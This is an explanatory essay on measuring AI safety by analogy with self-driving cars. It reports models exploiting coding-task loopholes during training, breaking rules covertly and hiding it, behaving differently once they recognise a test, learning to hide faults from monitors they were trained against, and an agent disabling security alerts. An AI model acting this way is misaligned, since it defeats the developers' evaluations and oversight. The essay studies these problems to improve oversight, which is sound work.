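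Training on a score adds the risk that the model learns to cheat. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) studies 325 reinforcement learning runs on coding tasks with known loopholes.

Deng and colleagues recorded when cheating became dominant, meaning the first training step at which at least half of a model's attempts exploited a loophole.

The models that cheated most before training were not always the first in which cheating took over. Cheating took over sooner when tasks went from easy to hard, and when the model made more attempts at each one. Deng and colleagues used ten runs with a small model to build a simulator that predicted the typical onset for a larger model with an error of 11.3%. Estimates from five real runs of the larger model had an error of 23.5%, because onset varies a lot between runs. By using the simulator to choose the order of tasks, they could train almost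 twice as long before cheating took over.

The method needs runs in which somebody has already detected the cheating, so it can't predict the onset of any kind of cheating that the detector misses. Similarly, a hard-braking rate can't reveal a pedestrian the vehicle never detected.

### Models that recognize a test

A driving planner can exploit a score without representing that it is being scored, and it drives the same way whether or not engineers are watching. A language model, however, may recognize that it is being tested and change its behavior. OpenAI has published excerpts in which models reason about hidden tests and whether a monitor would notice a broken rule.

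In September 2025 Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, and OpenAI reported on an attempt to reduce covert actions, in which a model breaks a rule and hides it. They trained two models against one type of covert behavior and measured the effect across a set of 26 evaluations:

| Model | Covert actions | Cases in which the model stated that it was being tested |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 13.0% → 0.4% | 2.3% → 4.5% |
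| o4-mini | 8.7% → 0.3% | 0.9% → 5.5% |

The researchers thought part of the improvement probably came from the models' greater awareness of being tested. If the models had always stated when they recognized a test, and each new case of recognition had prevented one covert action, recognition would explain 2.2 of the 12.6 points for o3 and 4.6 of the 8.4 for o4-mini. But a model can recognize a test without stating it, so the true share could be larger. The researchers also saw much higher rates of test recognition in an experimental training run aimed at capabilities, so recognition can increase even without training a model to behave well in tests.

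When a model recognizes that it is being tested, this can limit what an evaluator can conclude. Apollo tested early versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in January 2026 and found no flagrant misalignment. But the model often stated that it was being tested, and Apollo did not think the results provided much evidence, according to Anthropic documentation quoted by the online commentator Ivanov.

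The effect can also make a model look worse than it is. OpenAI studied models that often reason about what an evaluator wants, a behavior it calls metagaming. These models respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable test cases. Models that scored better in the tests still tended to do better in real use, so a test can help a developer choose between models even when it gives the wrong rate of misbehavior.

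A limit on test recognition could itself become a target. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways* reports that OpenAI's guidelines recommend tracking how often models recognize a test and setting thresholds that block further work. If developers measured recognition only by what models write, training could stop models from mentioning tests without making them less able to recognize one.

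### Keeping some signals out of training

Developers can protect a warning signal by leaving it out of the reward. Many language models write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and developers read it for signs of misbehavior. OpenAI's *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* explains that a model rewarded for how this reasoning looks may learn to write misleading reasoning. According to the Indian Express, the guidelines in OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, recommend that automated graders, the programs that score a model's work during reinforcement learning, should not see the chain of thought.

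Suppose 10 of 100 trained models have a hidden fault, and a monitor flags eight of them and no other models. The developer can discard the flagged models or train them until the flags disappear. Suppose the training fixes four of the eight and leaves the other four with faults that they have learned to hide from the monitor.

| Response to a flag | Models kept | Faulty models kept | Flags remaining |
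|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 100 | 10 | 8 |
| Discard the model | 92 | 2 | 0 |
| Train until the flag disappears | 100 | 6 | 0 |

Training against the monitor reduces the number of faulty models from ten to six without discarding any, so a developer in a hurry has a reason to do it. But the absence of flags is then much weaker evidence that a model is sound. If the developer trains the flagged models, 6% of the final set is faulty, compared with about 2% if the developer discards them. Training would have to repair all eight of the faulty models that were flagged to do as well as discarding them.

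Discarding models that fail the monitor can also make the monitor less reliable. If the developer keeps changing the training method until a model passes, it may select a method that produces faults the monitor can't detect. The risk is smaller than when training directly against the monitor, because the developer makes far fewer choices. Waymo's release board similarly keeps its decision separate from the metrics that engineers use every day.

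OpenAI's accidental grading shows that a written policy isn't enough to keep a signal separate from training. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* proposes that investigators also check the results, by asking whether training may have suppressed evidence of worse misalignment than a developer's incident records show.

### Why the analogy may be weak

People agree that crashes are harmful, can compare their frequency with a human rate, and usually learn about them quickly. Even so, a developer may need years of driving to detect a modest change in crash rates. For AI agents, the human benchmark is often missing. For example, OpenAI disclosed that one agent had disabled security alerts because it thought an instruction not to send Slack messages covered them too, but nobody publishes how often human employees make that mistake.

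Some people worry most about harms that have not happened, such as a permanent loss of human control over AI systems. Developers can't wait for such an event to check which metrics predicted it. At best, they can check metrics against less serious failures, but those may have different causes.

OpenAI wants developers to write a safety case before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. But it thinks it is hard to make one as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because new kinds of complexity emerge at each level of capability. An automated car's task changes little between releases, while a new language model may be able to do things that no earlier test covered. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, also see limits in how AI safety researchers have borrowed the safety case, and want to rethink its foundations.

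Maier, Maier and David (2025) go further in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, arguing that a trained model never fully satisfies its training objective, because the model has limited capacity, the data are finite and the training process is imperfect. The objective also only approximates what the developer wants. They conclude that developers can't tell in advance when further optimization will become harmful, so general-purpose AI needs a limit on optimization. If they are right, applying the driving practice of tuning, measuring and correcting to general-purpose AI could be dangerous, because a loss of control might be impossible to correct.

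The step from an imperfect objective to a severe failure is the weakest in this argument. Maier and colleagues consider it plausible that strong optimization worsens performance on the true goal by default. But in Karwowski and colleagues' toy environments, the true reward rose and then fell in only about a fifth of the experiments, and SimHack predicted the onset of one kind of cheating quite accurately. Both results come from small settings in which researchers could observe the failure. They show that severe failure is not inevitable, but they offer little help to a developer who doesn't know what failure to look for.

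### What transfers and what doesn't

The practice of comparing versions in the same situations transfers well from driving to AI safety. OpenAI takes real conversations, removes identifying details and has different models continue from the same point. For agents, another language model simulates the responses of software tools. Using the same situations keeps a new model from looking better just because it was given easier tasks. However, the simulated tool responses can be inconsistent and reveal that the task is artificial. Driving simulators that replay recorded traffic have a related weakness, because the recorded cars don't react to the vehicle under test.

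Counter-metrics and outside sources also carry over from driving to AI safety. *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI* (Thomas and Uminsky, 2020) recommends using several metrics, adding people's own accounts and involving those whom a system affects. It cites English hospitals under pressure to shorten emergency waits, where official figures showed that staff saw 90% of patients within four hours, but only 69% of patients in a survey reported being seen that quickly. The developer of an AI agent could similarly compare its monitors' records with reports from users and from companies whose systems the agent contacted.

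Outside evaluators can check the measurements as well as the model. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced in November 2026 that four organizations will work inside the company. According to ITPro, Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment evaluations, and Apollo will assess whether safeguards would detect a model that covertly worked against its developers. The protocols include disclosure of conflicts of interest, but OpenAI still controls the evaluators' access.

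Statistical claims based on long exposure, such as many miles driven, transfer poorly to AI safety. By Kalra and Paddock's formula, 300,000 test tasks without a failure would show with 95% confidence that a model's failure rate is below one in 100,000. This result assumes that the model behaves the same in tests as in real use. If it recognizes 99% of the tests and behaves well in those regardless of how it would behave in real use, only 3,000 tasks are informative, and the upper bound on the failure rate rises to one in 1,000. Adding more tests of the same kind helps much less than making them harder to recognize.

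Keeping test scenarios secret also protects less in AI safety than in driving. A vehicle can't prepare for a scenario it has never met, but a language model may recognize an unfamiliar test from its artificial details. Human benchmarks transfer only to tasks where people have measured human performance, such as finding errors in code. For harms without a human equivalent, developers have to act on warning signs before they know how well the signs predict harm.
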